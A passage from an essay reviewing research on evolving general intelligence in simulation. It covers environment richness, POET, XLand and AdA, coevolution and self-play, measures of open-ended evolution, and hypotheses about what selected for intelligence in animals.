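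Shorter tests in the early generations would reduce these figures. Even without that saving, a company could afford a serious attempt with small brains. Abstract tests also need almost no computation for simulating the world, which the published estimates left out. For small brains, the harder part is therefore designing the test. Legg wrote that a reliable, smooth fitness function can make even a very large search fairly easy, while a deceptive one can make a simple problem practically unsolvable, and that nobody knew which kind universal intelligence would turn out to be. The AIQ results don't settle this, because Legg and Veness used the test to rank finished agents and did not evolve any. For human-sized brains, computation is a serious obstacle even with a perfect test.

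## Whether richer environments evolve more capable agents

Abstract tests save computation by leaving out the physical world, but this is no help if general intelligence can evolve only in a world like the one our ancestors lived in. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a sceptic who objects that the virtual world must closely resemble the natural one. If the simulation had to be accurate down to every molecule, no computer could run it.

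They reply that an environment designed to reward reasoning should work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards quick reflexes and sharp eyesight. They point out that AI programs often develop in very abstract settings. Theorem provers, for example, work in a world of mathematical symbols. They argue only from plausibility, without experimental evidence.

In *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species* (2022), Hahm takes a position closer to the sceptic's. Hahm wants agents to have to survive and reproduce in a simulated ecosystem, because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence and agents can exploit a single score. Hahm thinks a world without even plants would be too simple to produce very sophisticated agents. The simulation should copy nature's web of interactions, but it doesn't need accurate physics or chemistry. The proposed world consists of virtual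 "atoms" as big as building blocks, which creatures eat, turn into offspring and give back when they die.

A "richer" environment can mean one with more varied challenges or one with more physical detail. Most of the relevant experiments changed the challenges and kept the physics the same.

### Bodies evolved on different ground

Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, evolved simulated creatures to travel as far as possible, either on flat ground or across rows of ice blocks. The ice was too slippery to push against, so a creature had to reach into the gaps between blocks. Block height and spacing each took seven values from 2.5 centimetres to 1.6 metres, giving 49 icy landscapes. Each landscape had 100 runs and 100 matching runs on flat ground, for a total of 9,800 runs and more than 100 years of processor time.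 The creatures had minimal brains so that any adaptation would have to show up in their bodies.

Auerbach and Bongard measured a body's complexity by how much the curvature of its surface varied. Bodies became more complex over time on both ice and flat ground, and faster than in control runs that picked parents at random. But the icy landscapes didn't consistently produce more complex bodies than flat ground did.

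That changed when Auerbach and Bongard selected for simple bodies as well as distance travelled. Many of the icy landscapes now produced significantly more complex bodies than flat ground. The exceptions included the landscapes with tall, widely spaced blocks, where creatures fell into the gaps and got stuck. Since no mutation helped them travel further, selection mostly favoured simplicity, and they ended up simpler than the creatures on flat ground.

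A harder world therefore made bodies more complex only when complexity was penalised and the creatures could meet the challenge. This is weak evidence about ability, though. *Criticality-Driven Evolution of Adaptable Morphologies of Voxel-Based Soft-Robots* relays the criticism that the complexity measure does not clearly show recognisable traits, such as how many limbs a creature has. The creatures also only had to travel across the landscape they had evolved in.

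Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, did test their creatures on new tasks. They evolved bodies made of a head and jointed limbs in three environments:

- flat terrain
- varied terrain, with a new random sequence of hills, steps and rubble in every trial
- varied terrain in which the creature also had to push a box to a target

Each run started with 576 bodies. Each body got a new neural network, which learned to control it through 5 million steps of reinforcement learning, and the final reward was the body's fitness. The algorithm then repeatedly picked four bodies, copied the fittest with a mutation, and trained the copy from scratch. A run trained about 4,000 bodies over some ten generations and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

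Gupta and colleagues then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new networks from scratch to control them on eight unfamiliar tasks, including climbing a slope, escaping from a hilly area and moving a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing environment beat bodies from flat terrain on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from varied terrain without the box beat the flat-terrain bodies on five of the six tasks that tested agility and stability, but did no better at handling objects. The gaps were wider with a fifth of the training, so the better bodies also made learning faster.

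This is close to the rover experiment that defined the bottleneck. The encoding, the learning algorithm and the scale of the search stayed the same while the environment changed, and the final test took place somewhere new. The environment clearly mattered, but Gupta and colleagues didn't also try a better encoding or a larger population, so the experiment can't show that it mattered most. Some of the new tasks also resembled the old ones. Box-pushers evolved claw-like arms, for example, and one of the tests was to push a box up a slope. Finally, only the bodies evolved, so the result is about how easy a body is to control, which is quite different from general intelligence.

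### Tasks that need memory

A much simpler experiment offers evidence about brains. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) evolved tiny networks to play a game like Tetris. Each network had two sensors, two motors and at most four elements in between. Blocks fell diagonally, and the network had to catch some sizes and avoid others. The sensors had a gap between them, so only a block at least three units wide could trigger both at once.

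The team ran four versions of the game, with 50 runs of 60,000 generations each. The scores are the average share of blocks that the final networks handled correctly.

| Task | Catch | Avoid | Average score | Runs ending with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | size 1 | size 3 | 94% | 13 |
| 2 | size 1 | size 2 | 94% | 22 |
| 3 | sizes 1 and 4 | sizes 2 and 3 | 83% | 0 |
| 4 | sizes 3 and 6 | sizes 4 and 5 | 80% | 0 |

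In task 1, a network can recognise a block to avoid from a single sensor reading, because only that block triggers both sensors. In task 2 it has to compare successive readings, and in task 4 it has to combine at least three. As the tasks required more memory, evolution more often produced networks whose elements fed signals back to one another. Six of the 13 perfect networks in task 1 had such feedback, compared with 16 of the 22 in task 2. In task 4, all eight networks that scored above 90% had it.

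When Albantakis and colleagues compared runs with similar scores, going from two block sizes to four, as in task 3, made only a marginal difference to the networks, because the demand for memory had hardly changed. Networks also evolved more internal structure when the game stayed the same but their sensors and motors were fewer or less reliable, since they had to remember what they couldn't see. Adding more kinds of object to a world therefore does little if the same internal structure can deal with all of them, and a world's difficulty depends partly on the senses of the agents in it.

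In a follow-up, *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) took networks that had mastered one version of the game and added new block sizes. When the new rules were consistent with the old ones, networks with feedback lost less of their score than networks without it, recovered faster, and were still ahead after another 30,000 generations. In this short report, Albantakis and Tononi claim the advantage only for changes consistent with the old rules, not for changes that reversed them.

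### Goals that change over time

An engineer can also add variety by changing the goal during the run. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, counted how many generations a random population needed to reach a given goal. In some cases it got there much sooner if the goal kept changing, even though the population spent part of its time evolving toward other goals.

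The biggest gains came when successive goals shared parts. For example, a circuit with four inputs might first have to detect whether the first two differ *and* the last two differ. Some generations later, the *and* changes to *or*. Both goals need the same two comparisons and differ only in how the results are combined.

*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains the speed-up with a simplified model that can be solved exactly. A fixed goal leaves large plateaus in the fitness landscape, where many genomes score the same and the population drifts. A plateau for one goal can be a steep slope for another, so switching between goals keeps the population moving. In the model, switching speeds up evolution more for harder goals. But switching between randomly chosen goals with no parts in common usually brings no speed-up and leads to what the paper calls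 "evolutionary confusion".

The explanation depends on modular networks, which have separate parts for separate subproblems, and the evidence that switching goals produces them is weaker. Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 that it does, because the best solutions for each goal lie close together among modular networks. In 2022 a team at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, tried to replicate one of their two experiments. The task was to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel retina, with the goal alternating between "left and right" and "left or right". According to the team's post, *Introduction*, the networks were no more modular with alternating goals than with a fixed one. This held across many mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods.

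The team called this a mostly failed replication, since they had used a simpler way of choosing parents and skipped the other experiment, which used logic circuits. They also measured the structure of the networks, not how fast the networks evolved, so their work did not test the 2007 speed-up. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* also reported a negative result, finding no increase in modularity under alternating targets for any combination of parameters it tried.

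One of the camp team's explanations is that two goals are too few. If the same switch keeps recurring, selection can favour a network tuned to that switch. Similarly, the food-and-poison networks learned only to reverse whatever had happened last. The team suggested drawing goals from a large set in which the goals share parts, and never using the same goal twice.

Even then, variety prepares a population only for some kinds of novelty. *Facilitated Variation* found that genomes that evolved under changing goals adapted well to new goals, provided these were related to the old ones, or in the paper's terms, belonged to the same "language". A rover bred in constantly rebuilt arenas might cope with a new maze, but there is no reason to expect it to do well at chess.

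### POET: evolving the environments as well

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argues that researchers should automate the design of environments along with the rest of AI development. An "AI-generating algorithm" would learn its agents' network architectures, their learning algorithms, and the environments they learn in. Clune considers the environments the hardest of the three and the least studied.

The first step in that direction was POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers that move across a two-dimensional obstacle course of stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground. POET keeps a list of up to 20 courses, each paired with its own walker, and works like this:

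1. Start with one easy, flat course and one untrained walker.
2. When a walker does well enough on its course, copy the course with small changes, such as a taller stump or a wider gap.
3. Discard the new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers. Keep the ones that differ most from earlier courses, and drop the oldest courses when the list is full.
4. Train each walker on its own course with an evolution strategy.
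5. From time to time, try every walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.
6. Repeat from step 2.

Step 5 matters most for deception. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along with a bent knee, which worked well enough that further training never changed it. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to stand upright to get over them. POET then moved its upright descendant back to the flat course, where it replaced the shuffler and went on to walk better than the shuffler had. When the researchers switched these transfers off, POET didn't solve any courses in the hardest category.

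Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on some of the difficult courses that POET had solved. The best scores were below 40, and success required 230. Training on a hand-made series of increasingly difficult courses that ended with the target worked for easier targets but failed on the hardest ones.

This is good evidence that a varied set of worlds can supply stepping stones that nobody planned. But the comparison has the same bias as the Picbreeder one, because the targets were courses that POET had already solved. POET might do badly on hard courses that someone else picked. It also produces specialists, since each walker only has to master its own course. The comparison didn't measure how well any of them would do on a course that was new to all of them.

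### XLand and AdA: one agent, many tasks

DeepMind built XLand (2021) to train single agents to handle as many tasks as possible. XLand is a three-dimensional world of ramps, platforms and simple coloured objects, and a program generates both the terrain and the goals. A goal might be to stand near a purple ball, or to hold a yellow cube while keeping an opponent away from it. The agent receives a description of its goal and images from a simulated camera.

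Agents trained by reinforcement learning, while an outer loop chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for them and copied settings from the more successful agents. Each agent in the final generation had trained for 200 billion steps on about 3.4 million different tasks, covering 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

DeepMind tested the agents on generated tasks they had never seen, and the agents earned at least some reward on all but a handful, which people couldn't solve either. They also managed some games that the researchers had written by hand and kept out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. When an agent didn't know what to do, it often moved objects around until it reached a state that counted as success. This method is somewhat general, but it works best in worlds where trying things at random is safe.

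The successor, AdA (2023), tests learning more directly. Its tasks have hidden rules, for example that two objects turn into a third when they touch. The agent gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between them, so it can use the first attempt to find out the rules. On unseen tasks written by hand, AdA improved over a few minutes of play about as fast as human players. Its network didn't change during play. It had already learned how to experiment, and it stored what it found in its memory.

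The AdA team also varied the number of training tasks. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on unseen tasks than agents trained on a pool of 200 million. The team then trained networks of different sizes on two equally large sets of tasks, one more complex than the other. Bigger networks gained less from the simpler set, so the team concluded that an environment without enough complexity can be a bottleneck to scaling.

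That is about the most direct support so far for leplen's worry. It also shows that the bottleneck depends on the starting point, since an engineer who had tested only small networks would have seen less reason to improve the environment.

XLand and AdA relied mainly on reinforcement learning, but their results are indirectly relevant to evolution because they show which kinds of environment favor general learners, whatever process produces them.

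### Does adding more environments keep helping?

The clearest measurements come from video games. In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. They trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new levels of the same game. Agents that had seen only a few hundred levels did well on those but much worse on new ones. In many of the games, agents had to train on around 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had seen.

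Kinetix, which Michael Matthews and colleagues published in 2025, uses tens of millions of randomly generated tasks in a two-dimensional world of blocks, wheels, joints and thrusters. A single agent trained on them could solve some human-designed tasks it had never seen. With a little extra training on a new task, it outperformed agents trained on that task from scratch, and it solved a few tasks that they could not.

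Companies now use the same approach to train language models to act as agents. Their environments are small software worlds with a database, some tools and a program that checks the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek automatically generated about 1,800 of them for its V3.2 model, released in December 2025. Reinforcement learning in these environments improved the model on three outside tests of tool use. An earlier model, whose reinforcement learning covered only coding and web search, didn't improve on those tests. The two models also differed in other ways, which may explain some of the gap, but the comparison suggests that skills learned in two areas don't automatically transfer to others. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports a similar result from 1,000 generated environments. Its agents trained only in those environments and still did well on tests that the researchers had not used to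 design the environments.

Language models bring so much knowledge to these environments that we can infer little from the results about how many worlds a population would need if it started with none.

Other researchers replace the hand-written simulator with a neural network. They train it on recordings until it can predict what happens next, then let an agent practise inside its predictions. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned such a world model from recordings of people playing Minecraft. An agent that practised only in this model then collected diamonds in the real game, which takes a long series of steps. DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates a new interactive world from a short written description and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. Later that year DeepMind put its game-playing agent SIMA 2 into worlds from Genie 3 and reported that it could find its way around and follow instructions.

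World models could give an engineer almost unlimited variety without any design work, although running a large neural network for every simulated moment takes far more computation than running a simple game. The variety comes from the recordings used to train the model, so an agent is unlikely to meet anything very different from what someone has already filmed or played. The model's predictions also contain mistakes, which agents would probably evolve to exploit over a long run. The demonstrations so far don't show whether agents become more general as the number of generated worlds grows, because Dreamer 4 stayed within one game and SIMA 2 started from a language model that already contained a lot of knowledge about the world.

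Performance on unseen tasks rises with the number of training environments in Procgen and AdA, and the results for software agents suggest that a wider range also helps. However, almost all of these tests use tasks that closely resemble the training tasks. Procgen's new levels follow the same rules as the old ones, and XLand's unseen goals use the same objects and kinds of instruction, so there is no reason to expect an XLand agent to manage an unrelated task such as balancing a budget. Training on more levels mostly removes the advantage of memorising them, so the agent has to learn the rules they share. For those rules to be as general as reasoning itself, the training environments must have little else in common.

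### Variety or physical detail?

Hardly any of the gains came from more accurate physics. Gupta and colleagues used the same physics engine for all three terrains. The falling blocks and logic circuits involve almost no physics, Kinetix is two-dimensional, and XLand is a simple, toy-like world. These results support Shulman and Bostrom over their sceptic, at least for abilities this modest.

Robotics gives a more direct comparison, because the final test takes place in the physical world. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a series of requested positions. The simulator was inaccurate, so the team randomised the friction, weights, delays and colours in every trial. The real hand then managed a median of 13 turns in a row before it failed, compared with a median of zero for a version trained without the randomisation. No single simulated hand behaved quite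 like the real one, but variety made up for the missing detail because the controller had a memory and had learned to adjust to whichever hand it was given.

But randomising friction helps only if the simulator models friction. Hahm makes the same point about the senses. A creature can't evolve a nose in a world without smells, and a simulated world contains only the signals that somebody programmed into it. Physical detail can also add variety. A real stick can serve as a lever, a weapon, fuel or a toy, and nobody had to list these uses. In a simpler world, someone has to program each use, or at least the rules it follows from.

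An engineer could test the effects of detailed physics and many worlds separately with four sets of runs, combining simple or detailed physics with few or many worlds. All four would get the same total computation, so the runs with detailed physics would have fewer trials. The surviving agents would then face new tasks in a world unlike any used in the runs. If detailed physics helped despite the fewer trials, the result would support the sceptic, and the missing term for the world in the published estimates would matter a great deal. The experiments above suggest that the runs with simple physics and many worlds would do best, but those experiments tested walking, pushing boxes and finding coloured objects. The sceptic could fairly reply that none of those requires much general intelligence.

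## Competition between evolving agents, and where it stalls

Agents can challenge one another, so an engineer doesn't have to build every challenge in advance. Suppose two rovers compete in an arena and the engineer scores each by the fraction of the pellets it collects. The scoring rule is hardly longer than before, but the task now changes as the rovers improve. At first, any rover that drives towards food wins. Once they all do that, the faster ones win. Then a rover that blocks its rival's path beats one that is only fast, and the next winner needs a way around blockers.

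This is coevolution, in which each population is part of the other's environment. The fitness function's description stays the same length as the challenges get harder, which is what an engineer with no list of stepping stones needs.

### Self-play in Go

The clearest success comes from self-play, in which an agent trains against itself or earlier copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo used it to beat the best human players at the board game Go. The first version had also studied human games, but a later one learned from self-play alone. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that AlphaGo won with moves that professionals would rarely have played. People who studied those moves did better against it, but further training kept producing versions that beat them. Agents trained through self-play have also reached or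 passed human level in chess, StarCraft II, Stratego and several other games.

Self-play works well partly because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. The result of a game between equals carries one bit of information, but if one side wins 99 games in 100, a result carries only 0.08 bits on average.

The skill stays narrow because an opponent can only pose challenges that the rules allow. Every position in Go is on the same board, so only knowledge of Go patterns helps an agent win. Hughes and colleagues add that the success is partly due to narrow rules, which keep the search small enough to be practical. Loosening the rules to get broader skills would also make those skills harder to find.

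### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tried competition in a looser game. They put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. On each step, the hiders got +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 96.

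The score didn't mention boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both.

| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the shelters and climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena first |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
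| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

The team had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Agents can ride a box only because a quirk in the simulation lets them push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground.

Competition didn't remove the need to design the world. When the team made the arenas less random, fewer of these strategies appeared. Details such as the minimum number of long boxes could greatly increase how many games the agents needed. Scale also mattered. The standard set-up, which updated the agents' network from batches of 64,000 short stretches of play, reached the fourth strategy in about 34 hours. With batches of 16,000 or fewer, the agents never reached it.

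As an alternative to competition, Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching unusual states, much as novelty search does. These agents moved the boxes a lot when the novelty score was based only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it was based on everything the agents could observe. A designer therefore had to choose what counted as interesting, which competition did not require.

The team then retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks in the same kind of world. They compared them with agents that had trained for novelty and with agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better at three tasks:

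- locking a box and returning to the starting point
- finding the right order in which to lock four boxes
- placing boxes on marked sites

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall. They also took slightly longer than agents that started from scratch to learn to build a shelter around an object, and ended up equally good at it, even though hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse. The differences were small and most comparisons used only three runs, so these results are weak evidence of any general ability.

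These agents used reinforcement learning, so a population that relied on selection would probably need even more games. Baker and colleagues also accept that this arena probably has no seventh strategy.

### Core War and the Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) applied competition to evolving programs using Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to crash each other. A warrior can overwrite an opponent's instructions, copy itself elsewhere or search for enemies before it attacks. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting just to keep up with their rivals. The hypothesis is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

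The method runs in rounds:

1. Start with one warrior.
2. Ask a language model to write new warriors and to modify existing ones.
3. Put each candidate into battle with the champions of earlier rounds. At every time step, the surviving programs share a fixed amount of fitness, so a warrior gains by lasting longer and by eliminating others.
4. Use MAP-Elites to keep good warriors of different kinds, and make the best one the new champion.
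5. Repeat from step 2 with the new champion added to the opponents.

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors separately against each of 294 fixed opponents written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 28% on average, so each was mainly a specialist against its own opponent.

The team then ran the full method 96 times from different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied more of them. One evolved warrior beat 80% of the human-written ones. The language model's unaided attempts had beaten under 2% on average, so most of this skill came from selection. The separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they beat, although their code stayed just as different. This convergence was weak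 and showed up only when the team pooled many runs. Kumar and colleagues compare it to eyes, which evolved separately in insects and mammals.

This is better evidence than hide-and-seek that changing opponents favour general strategies, because the test used unfamiliar opponents. But those opponents were all Core War programs, so a "general" warrior is one that can handle many styles of play within a single game.

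### How coevolution fails

Competition often produces no lasting progress. One common failure is cycling, which a simple version of hide-and-seek illustrates:

1. Most seekers search the left half of the arena first.
2. Hiders that go right survive, and soon most hiders go right.
3. Seekers that search the right half first now catch more hiders and take over.
4. Hiders that go left survive, and the populations are back where they started.

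Hiders and seekers keep adapting, but neither gets better at hiding or searching. A hider that watched the seeker before choosing a side would do better than one that always chose the same side. But if one mutation is enough to switch sides, the simple hiders can keep up without evolving the ability to watch.

The usual remedy is to keep old opponents in the test. Core War has cycles of this kind, in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer of them when each new warrior fought as many as ten earlier champions instead of only the latest one. But simulating more opponents takes more computation. Each new champion also makes up a smaller share of the test, so the fitness function changes less and less, which weakens the pressure that made competition attractive.

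Competition also fails when one side gets too far ahead. Suppose seekers become so fast that they catch every hider within a second. A hider that is slightly better at hiding now scores zero like the rest, so selection can't favour it. Every seeker gets the top score, so selection among seekers stops too. Mutation then gradually damages the skills that no longer affect the score. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU were stuck in the same way, except that here the agents themselves removed the differences in score that selection needs. Self-play largely avoids this, since both sides improve together.

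Both sides can also get stuck with mediocre strategies. Suppose the seekers drive around the edge of the arena and catch half the hiders, which sit still in the middle. A hider that moves is easier to spot unless it can also track the seeker, and a seeker that leaves the edge gets lost unless it has a memory. Each improvement needs several new abilities, and each ability on its own makes the agent do worse. Both populations therefore stay as they are, because competition hasn't produced the intermediate steps that would lead to better strategies.

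*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) describes the central difficulty as avoiding both the collapse of one side and a stable balance in which neither side innovates. It also cites Moran and Pollack (2019), who found that mixing cooperation with competition can make complexity grow more. That fits leplen's guess about human evolution, though greater complexity doesn't necessarily mean greater ability.

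These failures are hard to see from the scores. In a zero-sum game, the average score is the same however well the agents play. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) traces cycling, forgetting and collapse to the lack of a stable standard, because an agent's measured fitness and even its rank can change when its opponents do. Chess-style ratings can show whether agents beat their predecessors but, as Baker and colleagues note, not whether they have learned anything new. A fixed outside test, such as the 317 human-written warriors, avoids this problem.

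### Worlds without a score

Some researchers drop the fitness score and let agents compete for survival. Parasites evolved in Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, without anyone programming an ecology into it. They reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code.

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld (1994) is closer to a world of animals. Its agents see coloured pixels and have neural networks that learn during life. They can move, mate, attack one another, and eat food or other agents. An agent dies when it runs out of energy, and two agents have offspring if they meet and both choose to mate.

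Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, asked whether selection in this world makes brains more complex. They measured complexity by how far the parts of a network do different jobs while still working together. They ran ten normal simulations of about 400 generations each and recorded every birth and death. Then they reran each simulation without selection: at each recorded birth two random agents had a child, and at each recorded death a random agent died.

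Over roughly the first 4,000 of 30,000 time steps, complexity rose faster with selection than without it. The starting agents couldn't sustain their numbers, so they had to improve or die out. Complexity then levelled off in the runs with selection. By step 7,000 it was higher in the runs without selection, and it stayed higher to the end. Yaeger and colleagues conclude that selection had produced brains that were "good enough" and was now removing changes, including those that added complexity. In three of the ten runs, complexity rose again late in the run, apparently because a better behaviour had evolved.

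The team also tried selecting for complexity directly. This produced about three times as much complexity, but the agents mostly spun on the spot. Complexity is therefore a poor target for an engineer, and the levelling off doesn't prove that ability had stopped rising. It does suggest that selection for survival stops favouring more elaborate brains once simple ones are enough to survive.

### Measuring open-ended evolution

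Finding out whether a world has stalled requires some measure of progress. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed one that works on both simulations and fossils. For a simulation, it goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a type of component to follow, such as genes.
2. Give each gene a counter that increases for as long as the gene exists in the population. The count is the gene's activity.
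3. Run a "shadow" copy of the simulation in which survival is random. This shows how long a useless gene can last by luck.
4. Ignore genes in the real run that haven't lasted longer than luck would explain.
5. Check whether new genes keep passing this threshold, and whether the total activity keeps growing.

If no genes pass, adaptive evolution is absent. If genes pass but the totals level off, it is bounded, and if the totals keep growing, it is unbounded. By this test, life on Earth showed unbounded evolution, with families of fossil organisms as the components, but an artificial ecosystem called Echo did not. In a passage that Channon later quoted, Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system of the time would show it.

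Geb, a grid world created by Alastair Channon, passed the test in 2001. Its agents have evolved neural networks and have learned to follow, fight, flee from and mimic one another. Channon then looked for weaknesses in the test. One concern was that the shadow run gradually drifts away from the real one, which makes the comparison unfair. He later fixed this by repeatedly resetting the shadow to match the real run, and Geb passed the stricter version too.

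Passing shows that useful new genes keep arriving and lasting, but not that the agents are becoming more intelligent or even more complex. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, also note a dispute over whether a gene that persists must be beneficial. Channon admits that it is hard to see what Geb's agents are doing, and that nobody has observed behaviour much beyond the four kinds above.

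Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. The observer watches a series of products, such as successive versions of a Go program, and learns to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the expected error when someone who has seen the first t products predicts product number T. The series is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later product T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). With fixed knowledge, something harder to predict always lies ahead.
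- **Learnability:** if t < t′ < T, then L(t′, T) < L(t, T). Seeing more of the history always helps.

A television showing random static fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns all there is to know about static. One that keeps switching between unrelated random channels fails on learnability, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. AlphaGo meets both criteria for human observers, so a system can be open-ended without being general. Hughes and colleagues argue only that superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended.

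The definition also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs could teach an engineering student a great deal but mean nothing to a mouse. Nobody can watch forever, so in practice a system can only meet the definition up to some time limit.

### Why these worlds stall

One explanation is that the worlds run out of challenges. In Polyworld, agents only needed to find food and mates, and simple brains could do both. Hughes and colleagues report that even AdA, with its billions of tasks, began to level off after about a month of training. They blame both the limited range of tasks and the size of its network. They also expect POET to stop once its walkers can cross every terrain it can generate. Yaeger and colleagues expected richer surroundings to produce more complex brains, but hadn't yet tested this in Polyworld.

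Another explanation is that the simulations are too small. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) argues that computing resources at least partly limit artificial life, and cites an experiment on Geb that Channon reports in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*. Channon varied the length of the world's sides from 10 to 80 cells and the maximum number of neurons per agent from 20 to 160. He ran each combination 20 times and counted the different genes that helped build the most complex agent's brain.

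Enlarging only the world or raising only the neuron limit soon stopped increasing complexity, but doing both together kept increasing it throughout the range tested. Larger brains and the extra variety of a larger population were each of little use without the other. An engineer who changed world size and the neuron limit one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither was a bottleneck.

However, the growth was only logarithmic, so each doubling added about the same amount. Ten more doublings of both limits would add only ten more such steps, while allowing about 1,000 times as many neurons per agent and a million times as many agents, or a billion times as many neurons in total. Channon thinks matching nature's complexity in a practical amount of time will almost certainly require faster growth than this. He suggests looking for ways to let evolution produce major transitions, such as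 the change from single cells to many-celled bodies.

Soros and Stanley think the organisms themselves have to create new ways to live. Giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before trees. They propose four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution:

1. Individuals must do something non-trivial before they can reproduce.
2. New kinds of individual must create new ways to meet that requirement.
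3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how to interact with the world.
4. The possible size and complexity of individuals must have no built-in limit.

They tested the second condition in Chromaria, a flat world of coloured pixels. Each creature starts at the centre and has one chance to "plant" itself where the colours match its own body. Every creature that succeeds gets to reproduce, so there is no direct competition. Planted creatures stay in place, which gives later creatures new colours to match. In the control runs, creatures couldn't sense one another, so they could match only the original coloured border and white background.

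Soros and Stanley ran each version ten times, for 50,000 reproductions each. In all the normal runs, new colours and planting sites spread across the world. This happened in none of the control runs, where the creatures' paths varied only about a third as much in one set and 40% as much in the other. The result is clear but not very surprising, since the control removed most of the places where a creature could plant. The experiment also measured the variety of paths and colours, not intelligence, and 50,000 reproductions can't show whether the variety would keep growing.

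Polyworld's agents could see, attack and eat one another, but their brains still stopped becoming more complex, so interaction alone isn't enough to keep complexity growing. Soros and Stanley warn that interactions may be too restricted to create new opportunities, for example when predators simply bump into prey. A Polyworld agent can be food, a mate or an attacker, but no mutation can turn it into anything like a tree. In Chromaria, each new colour pattern can become somewhere to live, but only because the designers chose colour as the feature creatures have to match.

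## What selected for intelligence in animals

Polyworld and Chromaria contain only the selection pressures that their designers thought to include. An engineer who wants to include just those that favour intelligence has to know which pressures favoured it in nature, and biologists have argued about that for decades. Most of the evidence concerns brain size, which, unlike intelligence, can be estimated from fossil skulls. Brains use a lot of energy, so a species that evolves a large one presumably benefits from it.

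### Four hypotheses

The oldest hypothesis is that the difficulty of getting food selected for intelligence. The primatologist Katharine Milton compared howler monkeys and spider monkeys, which share the rainforests of South America. According to WGBH's *What gave some primates bigger brains* (2017), both live in groups of about ten, but howlers eat leaves all day while spider monkeys set out after sunrise to look for ripe fruit. Spider monkeys have bigger brains. Fruit grows in patches, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and eating it takes memory and skill. If this explanation is right, species whose food is hard to find or process should have larger brains.

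According to the social brain hypothesis, which Robin Dunbar developed in the 1990s from earlier ideas by Alison Jolly and Nicholas Humphrey, animals evolved intelligence to deal with other members of their group. A monkey has to keep track of who is allied with whom, and this gets harder as its rivals get better at it. If the hypothesis is right, species that live in larger groups should have larger brains. leplen's guess about an arms race among early humans fits this hypothesis.

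A third group of researchers emphasises culture. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models how brains, social learning and group life could evolve together. In this model, a large brain is more useful when there is more useful knowledge to learn from others, so brain size should correlate with how much a species learns socially.

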